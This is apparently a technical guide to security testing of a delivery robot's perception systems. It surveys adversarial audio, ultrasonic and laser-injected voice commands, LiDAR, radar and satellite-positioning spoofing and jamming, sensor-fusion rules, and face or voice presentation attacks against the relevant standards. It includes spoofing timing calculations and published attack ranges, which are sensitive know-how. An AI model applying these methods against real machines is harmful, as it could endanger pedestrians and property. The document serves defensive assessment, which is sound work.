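$$y(t) = \sum_k h_k\,(x+\delta)(t-\tau_k) + n(t)$$

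Each *k* is one path from the loudspeaker to the microphone, either direct or reflected off a wall or the ground. Sound on that path arrives with strength *h* and delay τ, and *n* is background noise. An echo that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later. At 16,000 readings a second, that delay is 160 readings, or half of one DeepSpeech frame. The echo therefore adds a second copy of the perturbation in the wrong place.

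Loudspeakers and microphones also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. Noise can drown out the perturbation. If speech reaches the robot at 70 decibels, the limit in its threat model, a perturbation 31 decibels quieter arrives at about 39 decibels, far below the noise of a busy road. Compression may especially damage a masked perturbation, because formats such as MP3 discard sounds that people are unlikely to hear.

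None of this makes an attack impossible. Attackers can average over simulated rooms and noise, just as they average over camera angles when designing a patch. Carlini and Wagner did this for random noise, which made the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. Qin and colleagues made perturbations that still worked in realistic simulated rooms, though they described this as progress towards an over-the-air attack. CommanderSong (2018) did work over the air, but *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* notes that it was tested only on music clips. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which concerns voice identification, trained a neural network to imitate playback and re-recording so that the attacker can allow for both in advance.

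*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) shows how much damage such an attack can do after playback. The experiment used 100 English utterances from three speakers, played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on smartphones. Its measure is the word error rate:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{\text{words replaced}+\text{words left out}+\text{words added}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

The word error rate after playback was 7.45% for ordinary recordings and 78.23% for altered ones. This comparison rules out the loudspeaker and the phones as the main cause of the errors. But the phone always faced the loudspeaker, indoors and at a fixed volume, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with a moving robot beside traffic.

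A word error rate also doesn't show whether an attacker can plant a command. A transcript could be 78% wrong and still contain "stop", or have a single error that removes it. Carlini and Wagner considered untargeted errors usually uninteresting because a misspelt word is of little use to an attacker. That view is too optimistic for the robot, since a missed "stop" could injure someone.

In both experiments, the attacker altered a recording in advance. An attacker in the street can't do that when a pedestrian shouts at the robot, and would need a sound that works over whatever the pedestrian says. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, points out that most earlier attacks don't work this way, but cites a 2024 attack on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, that does. Whisper outputs a special marker to end a transcript, and one short snippet of sound could make it output the marker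 too early. If the robot uses Whisper, the tester should play such a snippet through a loudspeaker while someone says "stop".

Making an over-the-air attack that people don't notice still seems difficult. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) reports that people can typically hear these attacks, and studies how making them quieter affects their success. This is less reassuring for the robot than for a speaker in someone's living room, because few people on a noisy street would investigate a strange hiss from a passer-by's phone.

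### Commands sent by ultrasound or light

Some hidden commands are audible but too distorted for people to understand. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) points out that a device's owner can still hear these sounds and become suspicious, and proposes ultrasound instead.

Ultrasonic commands rely on the uneven response of microphone circuits described earlier. *DolphinAtack* (2017), which introduced the attack that later papers call DolphinAttack, explains why the microphone's own filter doesn't stop them. The filter removes high frequencies, but the command has already been converted to ordinary speech frequencies when it reaches the filter. The attack worked on speech systems including Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa.

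The attack's range was short, at most about 1.75 metres according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023). The attack in *Inaudible Voice Commands* succeeded every time on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* reports that later researchers reached 7.6 metres by dividing the signal among several ultrasonic loudspeakers.

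Modulated light, the other hardware route described earlier, reaches much farther. *Light Commands* (2020) reports that commands sent this way worked on devices running Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Facebook's Portal from more than 100 metres away and through clear glass. It also describes weaknesses in how voice assistants control other products, which an attacker can then exploit to compromise locks and cars.

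The robot's threat model limits attacks on the microphone to 5 metres, which was reasonable for audible speech but wrongly excludes the 7.6-metre ultrasonic attack and a light beam from across the street. The assessor should add a separate entry for each. The entry for light should require a clear view of the microphone's opening instead of a short distance.

*Sirens' Whisper* (2026) still reports success with near-ultrasonic commands on two smartphones and a commercial microphone, including from the side. If a supplier claims that microphones made since the earlier demonstrations have solved the problem, that claim needs to be backed by a test of the robot's own microphone.

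### An audio test for the robot

The tester should begin with the simplest attacks: shouting "open" from the pavement, playing a recording of someone saying it, and playing loud noise while a person says "stop". If any of these works, an optimised attack adds little to the finding.

The tester should play altered recordings and audible hidden commands to the finished robot from different positions and in different surroundings. A reasonable set is 1, 3 and 5 metres, from in front and from the side, in a quiet street, beside traffic and in a doorway where walls produce strong echoes. The test needs at least two loudspeaker models, since an attack may depend on one model's frequency response. The robot should be moving in some trials, because its motors and wheels make noise next to the microphone. If the robot compresses speech before sending it to a server, the test must include that step.

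Each trial needs a comparison with the original recording, played from the same place at the same volume. For attacks that suppress a command, the comparison is a person saying "stop", once with the loudspeaker silent and once with it playing ordinary noise as loud as the attack. The ordinary noise is a control, like the random colours in the bag test.

The report should give separate results for three events:

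- the transcript contains the attacker's exact command;
- a real command is missing from the transcript;
- the robot acts, for example by opening the compartment or failing to stop.

It should also give the sound level at the microphone and the distortion in decibels, with the method of calculation, because a figure based on peaks can't be compared with one based on average loudness. As with patches, small samples limit what the results can show, so one hundred utterances from three people are a weak basis for predicting how the robot will respond to a fourth person.

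Testing whether people notice the attack requires a separate experiment. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), a study of vocal masks that shares its main title with the 2018 paper, asked seven people to type what they heard in 34 altered recordings each. They wore headphones and often replayed a recording to complete a sentence. This method measures intelligibility well, but people may transcribe a sentence perfectly and still notice a strange buzz behind it.

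For the robot, listeners should hear each sound once, through the loudspeaker, with street noise. The tester could play the original and altered versions in random order and ask which one sounded wrong. People who can't hear a difference will be right about half the time. A second group, who don't know about the attack, should say what they heard. The number of listeners also matters, because even if seven people notice nothing, up to 35% of the public still might, according to the formula used for the patch trials.

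Tests that use ultrasound or light need a specialist laboratory, partly because people can't sense how strong the exposure is. The tester should examine the microphone's output as well as the transcript. If speech appears in that output when the room is silent, the hardware is vulnerable, even if the current recogniser ignores the command. A software update could make the recogniser respond to the same signal.

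### Defences for voice control

Software can't simply filter out an ultrasonic command, because the microphone has already converted it into a signal that looks like speech. A defense has to block the ultrasound before it reaches the sensitive parts of the microphone, or detect traces that the conversion leaves in the signal. A cover that blocks the direct path to the microphone may help against commands sent by light. None of these measures works against an altered recording played at ordinary frequencies.

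A supplier may also add noise or compress the sound to disrupt perturbations. The 2018 results suggest that this makes attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, since louder perturbations still worked after either treatment. The tester should therefore design new attack recordings with the defence switched on. The defence is still useful if it forces the attacker to make the perturbation loud enough for people to notice.

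A **liveness check** tests whether a living person is speaking. The robot might look for moving lips, or compare several microphones to see whether the sound comes from where a person is. The check could reject commands from a laser that reaches only one microphone, but it could also reject a real "stop" from someone behind the robot or wearing a face covering. The robot should require the check for "open", where a mistaken refusal only causes delay, and accept "stop" without it.

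**Confirmation before a consequential action** works whichever attack produced the command. But if the robot asks "Shall I open the compartment?" and accepts a spoken "yes", the attacker can send the answer by the same route. The phone code suggested for the parcel lock avoids this problem. Confirmation doesn't help when an attack suppresses a command, because no command arrives to be confirmed. To protect against suppression, the robot needs a physical stop button and obstacle detection that works without speech.

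### What the standards require

The most direct requirement is in a specification for consumer products, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things; Requirements for Smart Voice-controlled Device* (2024). Provision SVD 7.13-1 states that a device "shall validate the voice input to filter out hidden voice commands". The device must also respond only to human voice input. A note explains that hidden commands may be outside the range of human hearing or hidden under noise, and that an attacker may have created them through adversarial machine learning.

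This provision is much more specific than the AI guidance discussed so far, such as NIST's single sentence on audio, but it gives testers no test method, distance, sound level or pass mark. It covers only commands that the device should reject, not sounds that make it miss a real "stop". The term "human voice input" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include a recording of a person played through a loudspeaker. The specification excludes industrial devices and voice assistants built into vehicles, so the robot's supplier could use it as a model but probably couldn't claim that it applies.

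A newer document, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), is less specific about sound. It is a draft harmonised standard for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The draft entered a combined public enquiry and vote in July 2026. The German standards body DIN has a project page of the same title, which gives 19 August as the start date for work on adopting it.

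None of the 19 entries in the draft's table of threats names a hidden, ultrasonic or light-borne command. The closest is a general entry about someone misusing a function that can cause harm. The draft requires assistants to validate data from outside, but it defines validation as rejecting input that doesn't fit an accepted pattern, and gives an email address as its example. An inaudible "open the door" would pass this check because it fits the pattern of a valid command.

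The draft's authentication rules are more useful, because they become stricter as the possible harm increases. A spoken command for a function with a high potential for harm requires "normal" authentication in a private home and the stronger "enhanced" level in a shared area. The lower level for private homes assumes that residents control who gets near the device. *Light Commands* contradicts that assumption, since the attack works from across the street through a closed window. The draft also covers assistants in residential settings but not in places open to the public, so it doesn't apply to a robot on a pavement.

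A supplier can therefore declare that it meets SVD 7.13-1 with very little evidence. On the form at the back of ETSI's 2024 specification, the supplier enters a "Y" and information on the measures taken, so a sentence about a microphone filter could complete the entry. An assessor should ask which sounds the supplier played, from what distance, and how often the device acted on them.

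## Testing ranging and positioning sensors under road-vehicle rules

The delivery robot uses LiDAR to detect obstacles and satellite positioning to choose its route. Many cars also carry radar, which detects obstacles with radio waves. All of these sensors time signals, so an attacker who sends a signal at the wrong moment can make them report a false distance or position, even if the software that uses their readings has no flaw.

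### How false distances and positions arise

A LiDAR scanner sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after time *t*, the object's distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond. An attacker at distance *a* can detect the pulse with a light sensor, wait for a time τ and fire a pulse back. The scanner then reports an object at

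$$d' = a + \frac{c\,\tau}{2}$$

A longer wait moves the phantom farther away. To place the phantom closer than the attacker, the delay τ must be negative, meaning the attacker fires before the LiDAR's own pulse arrives. For example, an attacker 12 metres from the robot must fire about 47 nanoseconds early to create a phantom at 5 metres. That requires predicting the next pulse, so random pulse timing makes a LiDAR harder to spoof. The attacker also has to follow the scan, because the LiDAR assigns each echo to the direction it is measuring at that moment.

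*SoK*, a 2022 review of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, describes three ways to produce the same false points: projecting laser light, changing an object's shape and placing objects in the scene. The last two don't require a laser. Random pulse timing doesn't protect against a specially shaped object, because the object reflects the sensor's own pulses.

Radar measures distance in the same way as LiDAR. It also measures speed from the frequency of the echo, which rises when an object approaches. A radar with wavelength λ converts a frequency shift Δ*f* into a speed of λΔ*f*/2. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, an extra 1,000 Hz adds about 2 metres a second. An attacker can create a phantom object that seems to approach by returning the radar's signal with a delay and a frequency shift. Strong radio noise can hide a real object's echo.

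A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An error of 100 nanoseconds in one arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by 30 metres. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with counterfeits and gradually shift the reported position. An attacker can also record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another, so that the receiver reports its position as the place where they were recorded.

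The 2022 *SoK* rates satellite spoofing as more mature than other kinds of sensor spoofing. It could make the robot deliver a valuable parcel to the wrong address, so the tester should include it even though machine-learning researchers have paid more attention to LiDAR. The tester should feed false signals to the receiver through a cable or in a shielded room, since broadcasting them outdoors could mislead other people's receivers.

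### Measured attacks on LiDAR

*A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) records a low-cost LiDAR spoofing attack from 2015 and a 2017 attack on the VLP-16, a Velodyne scanner. A 2019 team found that adding false points to a scan did not reliably create an obstacle, because the machine-learning model that detects objects also had to recognise the points as an object. The team therefore optimised the points against the model, much as an attacker optimises a patch, and claimed a 75% success rate. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), the method could place a phantom obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of a vehicle running Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

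*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) introduced an attack that no longer required knowledge of the model's internals. The equipment used could reliably spoof at most 200 points on a VLP-16 scanner. The severe driving consequences the paper cites came from Apollo's simulator, so they are weaker evidence about a complete vehicle than the point count is about the scanner.

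These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes a study that compared first-generation scanners with newer ones. The newer scanners randomise their timing and give their own pulses a recognisable pattern, called pulse fingerprinting. These features make it hard to inject false points in a chosen shape. But the study found a way to remove real objects from a newer scanner's data without synchronising with its pulses.

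Testing only for false obstacles is not enough, because a supplier could replace an old scanner, show that false obstacles no longer appear and still have a robot that fails to detect pedestrians. *Navigating Threats* also describes equipment that can inject thousands of points, so a limit of 200 points would no longer represent a well-equipped attacker. In an experiment it describes, the attacker drove at a similar speed to the victim.

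*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains how an attack can hide objects without careful timing. The attacker fires pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so nearly every measurement receives several false returns. These overwhelm the real echoes and turn the scan into near-random noise. The paper cites earlier research in which existing mitigations did not prevent serious failures such as failing to detect pedestrians.

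Software that examines only the final points can't reliably repair such a scan, because the false points look statistically the same as real ones. The paper proposes a defence that uses the full waveform, a record of the returning light before the scanner reduces it to points. If a supplier claims to filter out jamming, the assessor should ask whether the filter receives the full waveform or only the points. A filter that receives only points might detect the noise and stop the robot, but it probably can't recover the missing pedestrian.

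LiDAR attacks can also mislead a robot about its own position. Many robots compare successive scans to estimate their movement and build a map, a method known as SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) injected false points shaped and timed to skew that comparison. Earlier attacks often failed in streets and buildings, where the scanner has many real features to match, but *D-SLAMSpoof* reports much greater success there.

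Its defence compares the LiDAR's estimate of movement with one from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Inertial sensors suit this comparison because a laser aimed at the LiDAR doesn't affect them. Nagata and colleagues report that the defence accurately detects spoofing and reduces the resulting position error.

However, inertial estimates drift. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.05 m/s², that is 10 cm after 2 seconds but 90 metres after a minute, so the comparison is useful only over short periods. Suppose the robot raises an alarm when the two estimates differ by more than 20 cm over 2 seconds. An attacker who stays just below that limit could shift the position by almost 30 metres in five minutes, unless the robot also checks for a steady error in one direction. The tester should therefore try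 a slow attack as well as a sudden one.

TheTEST procedure from the road-sign experiments also works here, with a few additions. The report should name the LiDAR model and firmware version, since a result from one generation doesn't apply to the next. The tester should try to create a phantom obstacle, remove a real one and shift the estimated position, with the robot both stationary and moving. The control is the same scene with the attack laser switched off.

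### What the vehicle rules require

The main security rule for road vehicles is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply it may approve a new vehicle type only if the manufacturer meets its requirements. It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses, trailers, motorcycles and similar vehicles with at least one electronic control unit.

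A pavement robot probably fits none of these categories. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that UN expert groups named delivery robots as a use case that may need to be considered as a future category. The robot's supplier can therefore use Regulation No. 155 as a model but shouldn't present its assessment as a type approval.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, reduce the risks it finds and test whether its measures work. It must consider every threat listed in Part A of Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". An approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer hasn't considered all the listed threats.

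The list was drawn up with connected cars in mind, and most of its entries concern servers, software updates, messages and stored data. An amendment that took effect in January 2024 was supposed to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The current list still doesn't name LiDAR, radar or cameras. These are the closest entries for the attacks discussed so far:

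| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signal | 4.1, spoofing of messages, with satellite navigation as an example | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages | The threat fits well, but a rebroadcast signal may contain authentic messages |
| Laser pulse into LiDAR, or radio signal into radar | 16.3, "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" | Security controls on systems with remote access | The threat fits on a broad reading; the mitigation doesn't |
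| The same attacks | 32.1, which includes manipulating the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor; access controls don't stop a laser |
| Sticker on a road sign | None | None | The manufacturer has to recognise it as another relevant risk |

The poor fit of the listed mitigations matters less because UNECE requires the manufacturer to use another appropriate mitigation if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. An assessor should therefore reject an argument that access controls are enough against laser pulses simply because Annex 5 lists them.

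Testing is a bigger weakness. The approval authority tests a sample of the manufacturer's measures and concentrates on risks the manufacturer rated high. If the manufacturer rates LiDAR spoofing as a low risk, the authority may never test it. The regulation specifies no laser power, distance or number of trials for such a test.

The regulation requires vehicles to provide data for investigating attempted and successful attacks. For LiDAR, that would probably mean keeping some raw scans as well as the list of detected obstacles.

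#### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

A newer rule concerns the driving system as a whole. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the rule, UN Regulation No. 185, covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two categories of light vehicle. The UN vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes it as part of the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

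Regulation No. 185 is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A parallel set of rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also calls for one. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for No. 26 requires simulations, track tests, real-world tests and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the forum plans at least two rounds of amendments to both documents, with final drafts due by January 2029.

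For sensor attacks, a safety case works better than a list of threats because it addresses how the vehicle behaves. An argument that a vehicle drives safely is incomplete if it depends on nobody pointing a laser at the vehicle. Approval under Regulation No. 155 wouldn't be enough to show that the vehicle is safe either, since by its own terms that regulation doesn't restrict the requirements of other UN regulations.

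### Whether stickers and light pulses fall between security and safety

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign intends to cause harm but doesn't break into any system. A manufacturer's security and safety engineers might each treat this as the other team's problem, so both teams could follow their own standards and still leave the attack out.

The security engineers can argue that sticker and laser attacks fall outside the definition of cyber security in Regulation No. 155, which is protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker does not threaten any component, and the camera records it as designed. Even a laser pulse leaves the LiDAR undamaged and its software unchanged.

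The safety standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't see well against low sun. An adversarial sticker seems to fit this description exactly, since it makes a working system misread an unusual scene. But engineers usually judge such hazards partly by how often the conditions occur. A pattern that would appear by chance once in a billion journeys looks negligible, yet an attacker can put it up on purpose and leave it there for every passing vehicle. A safety analysis based on natural frequencies would therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

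Two other standards might close the gap. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity risk assessment for road vehicles, and a manufacturer could use it to assess a laser attack if it lists the LiDAR's measurements among the things to protect. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It may apply to how a model responds to a sticker, but a phantom LiDAR point is already false when the model receives it. The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 only in a footnote, as examples of what an approval authority's staff should know, and doesn't mention ISO/PAS 8800. A certificate for any of these standards therefore doesn't by itself show that the manufacturer considered sensor attacks.

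There is a good case that Regulation No. 155 covers these attacks anyway. UNECE defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, and the definition doesn't mention breaking into a system. Entry 32.1 is even stronger evidence, because it lists holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor as a threat, although doing so changes no software and sends no message. A laser pulse interferes with a LiDAR in much the same way, from farther away.

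This reading seems right for the laser. It is less certain for the sticker, because the attacker alters a public sign and never touches the vehicle or sends anything to it. The phrase "any other relevant risk" is broad enough to include stickers, but the manufacturer decides whether they are relevant. Since researchers have published these attacks for years, a manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving them out.

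Vassilev and colleagues note that robustness to adversarial attacks may matter for safety as well as security, but leave the exact relationship to future work. An assessor can avoid much of the argument over which of the two covers an attack by asking for one record of each attack that names the team responsible, the test and the result. If the security file refers to the safety file for stickers and the safety file doesn't mention them, the manufacturer has left a gap, whichever file should cover them.

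### Checking sensors against each other

The most common defence is to compare several sensors. ATLAS recommends using several kinds of sensor to "avoid a single point of failure susceptible to physical attacks", according to PromptRiskDB, an independent website that reproduces ATLAS entries. This is the only mitigation the website lists for Physical Environment Access. Regulation No. 155 similarly suggests that correlating data from different sources could reduce attacks on sensors, but places this suggestion beside entries about falsified mileage and other driving data.

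Vassilev and colleagues are more cautious. They report that redundant information across modalities doesn't necessarily make a model robust when an attacker alters just one of them. Training a model on ordinary data from several sensors doesn't seem to help either. Adversarial training might, but it may require too many resources as the number of combinations grows. Researchers have also built attacks that alter several modalities at once.

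The two positions are compatible because they concern different designs. The ATLAS entry recommends having more than one sensor, while the NIST report discusses a single model that combines data from several sensors. The camera and LiDAR nearly always agree in ordinary training data, so a model may learn to rely mostly on the more informative one and never learn what to do when they conflict. An attacker who fools that sensor could then fool the whole model.

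The ATLAS advice is sound if the sensors respond to different physical signals, each can detect the hazard on its own, and the machine has a rule for when they disagree. The inertial check by Nagata and colleagues meets these conditions over short periods. Their result is good evidence for that check, but it doesn't show that adding a camera to a LiDAR would work equally well.

Distance can undermine the second condition. In the fusion research mentioned in the discussion of repairs, the attacks that still worked were on long-range tracking, possibly because a distant object gives the camera little information. At the focal length used in the patch example, a person 50 cm wide is only 10 pixels wide in the image at 50 metres. If the camera can't reliably detect a real person at that distance, its failure to detect one is weak evidence that the LiDAR is wrong.

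Redundant LiDARs of the same model may respond to the same laser in the same way, so a supplier shouldn't count them as independent checks. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* lists overlapping LiDARs among the defences that one team proposed, along with a narrower receiving angle and random pulse directions and waveforms. The team acknowledged that none of these met all the survey's criteria, which include detecting an attack quickly.

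MITRE's July 2026 entry on AI red teams, groups that simulate attackers, is useful for planning these tests. It calls for a threat model that includes "digital and physical attack paths", and for separate measures of the AI's performance and the effect on the whole system. For the robot, the tester should attack the LiDAR alone, the camera alone and then both together, each time reporting the output of each sensor's software, the combined result and the robot's movement.

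### A false obstacle in front of the robot

Suppose an attacker uses a laser to create a phantom obstacle 3 metres in front of the delivery robot. The LiDAR detects an obstacle, but the camera's detector finds none. The robot would get the same two readings if a real person stood there carrying the patterned bag that hides people from the camera's detector. It can't distinguish the two cases from these readings alone, so its response depends on the fusion rule, which combines the readings into a decision.

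The simplest rules are to stop if either sensor reports an obstacle, or to stop only if both do. If the sensors' errors are independent, and the camera misses a real person with probability *m*꜀ and the LiDAR with probability *m*ₗ, the chances of missing that person are

$$\text{either sensor: } m_c\,m_l \qquad\qquad \text{both sensors: } 1-(1-m_c)(1-m_l)$$

Suppose the laser makes the LiDAR report a nonexistent obstacle in 80% of trials, while the camera reports one in 1%. Suppose also that the bag makes the camera miss a person in 90% of trials, while the LiDAR misses a person in 2%.

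| Rule | Stops for the phantom | Misses the person with the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either sensor reports an obstacle | 80.2% | 1.8% |
| Stop only if both sensors report an obstacle | 0.8% | 90.2% |

The second rule almost eliminates the phantom but makes the bag extremely dangerous. For a machine that can injure people, stopping when either sensor reports an obstacle is clearly better, even though an attacker can exploit this to block the pavement. The 1.8% holds only if the attacker leaves the LiDAR alone. If the attacker also jams the LiDAR so that it misses 95% of people, the robot will miss the person in 85.5% of trials.

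Averaging the sensors' confidence can hide the same problem. Suppose the robot gives the LiDAR a weight of 0.6 and the camera 0.4, and stops when the combined score reaches 0.5. A clear phantom might score 0.9 on the LiDAR and 0.1 on the camera. The combined score is 0.58, so the robot stops. The person with the bag might score only 0.7 on the LiDAR because the scanner detects them partly from the side. If the camera again scores 0.1, the combined score is 0.46, and the robot keeps going and hits the person.

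A majority vote needs a third sensor, such as a short-range ultrasonic one. The robot would then ignore a phantom that appears only on the LiDAR, and it would stop for the person with the bag if both the LiDAR and the ultrasonic sensor detect that person. An attacker would have to fool two sensors to get a wrong result. If one model learns to combine the data, no simple rule can be used to predict the outcome, so the tester has to try both attacks on the finished model and repeat them after each retraining.

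The robot moves slowly enough to respond more gradually. When the sensors give conflicting readings, it could slow from 1.5 to 0.5 metres a second, which would cut its braking distance from 75 cm to about 8 cm if it decelerates at 1.5 m/s². It could then measure again from a slightly different angle and stop if the LiDAR still detects an obstacle. After ten seconds, it could send a picture to a remote operator, who would easily recognise a person carrying a brightly patterned bag.

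This response lets an attacker delay the robot for perhaps a minute, which is acceptable on a pavement but may not be in the middle of a road. The robot should therefore wait for its sensors to agree before it starts to cross. If the phantom appears halfway across, stopping could expose the robot to traffic, but continuing could injure a real person detected only by the LiDAR. The tester should run the attack both on the pavement and on the crossing, because a rule that passes in the first place could fail in the second.

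## Testing face and voice identification against masks, recordings and injected media

The assessor has more guidance for testing the delivery robot's face and voice check than for testing it against stickers, hostile sounds or laser pulses. An international standard for testing physical attacks on biometric systems has existed since 2017, and other bodies have since set pass marks using its measures. Much of the method would also suit other AI systems, but the pass marks would not.

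ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the second edition of Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 30107 series, defines what to measure in testing and how to report the results, but sets no pass mark for products. A supplier that claims to have "passed ISO 30107-3" should therefore explain whose pass mark it used.

### Instruments and species

In a presentation attack, someone tries to fool the sensor with a mask, photograph, recording or other artefact, called the attack instrument. Instruments made by the same method from different people's features form a species. For example, paper masks of 15 people, all made on the same printer, are one species, and silicone masks of the same 15 people are another. Several paper masks of one person are only a series. A series helps to show how much the masks vary, but not whether the method works on other faces.

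Testers often call the production method a "recipe". Species are useful because a recipe lets others repeat a test and tell which masks it left out. They can do neither if a supplier reports only a test "against masks". The patterned bag that hides a person could also have a recipe, giving the optimisation method, printer, fabric and size.

ISO/IEC also distinguishes impostors, who want to pass as someone else, from concealers, who want to avoid recognition. The tester would count success differently for each. An impostor is the main threat to the parcel lock, while the person with the bag resembles a concealer.

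### The error rates

Three measures matter most for the robot. For a species *s*,

$$\text{APCER}_s=\frac{\text{attacks of species } s \text{ classified as genuine}}{\text{attacks of species } s \text{ presented}}$$

$$\text{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine presentations classified as attacks}}{\text{genuine presentations made}}$$

$$\text{IAPAR}_s=\frac{\text{impostor attacks of species } s \text{ accepted by the whole system}}{\text{impostor attacks of species } s \text{ presented}}$$

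The first two, the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate, apply to the attack detector alone. The third, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), applies to the complete system, including the software that compares the face with the enrolled sample. A poor mask might get past the detector but look too little like the recipient to open the lock. The IAPAR is therefore the better measure of the risk to a parcel, while the APCER helps the supplier find out which component failed.

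An attack rate means little without the corresponding error rate for genuine users. A detector that classified every face as a mask would have an APCER of zero, but it would reject every genuine recipient. The 2023 edition adds a measure for the whole system, the sum of the IAPAR and the false reject rate at one fixed threshold. If a lenient setting accepts 6% of attacks and rejects 2% of genuine recipients, while a strict one accepts 1% and rejects 12%, the sums are 8% and 13%. The lenient setting scores better because the sum weights both errors equally, even though a rejected recipient can usually try again or enter a code, whereas a stolen parcel is gone. The supplier should therefore report both rates as well as their sum.

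#### Why the worst species matters

Suppose a laboratory tries three species against the robot, with 50 trials each.

| Species | Attacks accepted | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Video on a tablet | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 9 of 50 | 18% |
| All trials pooled | 10 of 150 | 6.7% |

The pooled figure would meet a limit of 7%, but an attacker who knows these results will use a silicone mask. The pooled figure also depends on how many times the laboratory tries each type of attack. Another 150 failed attempts with printed photographs would lower it to 3.3% without any change to the robot.

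ISO/IEC gives a more extreme example with ten species, each presented 100 times. One system detects 90% of all attacks, because it catches every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. Another detects 85% of the attacks from each species. The first is worse for security, since anyone who discovers the tenth species can defeat it every time. The first would be better only if something else, such as a guard who would notice a mask, stopped attackers from using that species.

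The most successful species may also be the hardest to make. ISO/IEC therefore grades "attack potential", which covers the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation, and reports the most successful species at each grade. In the example, the robot might have a rate of 2% against someone with a printer and a tablet, and 18% against someone who can make a silicone mask. These figures are much more useful than 6.7% to an operator, who can compare them with the value of the parcels.

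Fifty trials still leave a lot of uncertainty. Zero successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to 5.8%, by the formula used for the patch trials, and nine successes is consistent with a rate of about 9% to 31%.

### The pass marks

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), SP 800-63A-4, covers how an online service establishes who someone is before it opens an account. A companion volume, SP 800-63B-4, covers how existing users log in. Both are written mainly for US government services. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, publishes the *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). It has one programme for biometric components in login devices and another for remote face checks against an identity document.

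| Requirements | Limit on the IAPAR | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, remote identity checks | Below 7% | "Shall" |
| NIST, logging in | Below 7% | "Should", although attack detection itself is mandatory for faces |
| FIDO Alliance, components at BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% for each species | Condition of certification |
| FIDO Alliance, components at BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% for each species | Condition of certification |
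| FIDO Alliance, remote face checks | 7% for each species and below 4% across all attacks | Condition of certification |

The limit for remote identity checks does not mention species, but NIST requires the tests to conform to the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, which defines the IAPAR separately for each species. On the natural reading, the IAPAR for every species must stay below 7%, so a supplier could not use the pooled 6.7% to claim that the robot passes.

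NIST's login rules became stricter during drafting. FaceTec, which sells face checks, complained that the 2024 draft made attack detection optional and recommended a 15% limit on successful attacks. The final text requires detection for face recognition and lowers the recommended limit to 7%.

FIDO certification uses 15 test subjects and 14 species, six in an easier group called Level A and eight in Level B. For remote face checks, the combined limit allows at most seven species to reach the individual limit of 7%, assuming a laboratory makes the same number of attempts with each species. Eight would give 4.0% overall and fail, even if the other six never succeeded. According to its revision history, a January 2018 draft by the FIDO Alliance was much looser, requiring less than 20% for most species but letting one in each group reach almost 50%.

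The supplier chooses the acceptance threshold, and the laboratory must keep it fixed throughout the test. This prevents the supplier from using a strict setting for masks and a lenient one for genuine users. Other AI tests could easily copy the rule. For instance, a supplier of the robot's person detector should have to use the same confidence threshold in the patch test as it used to produce its false alarm figures.

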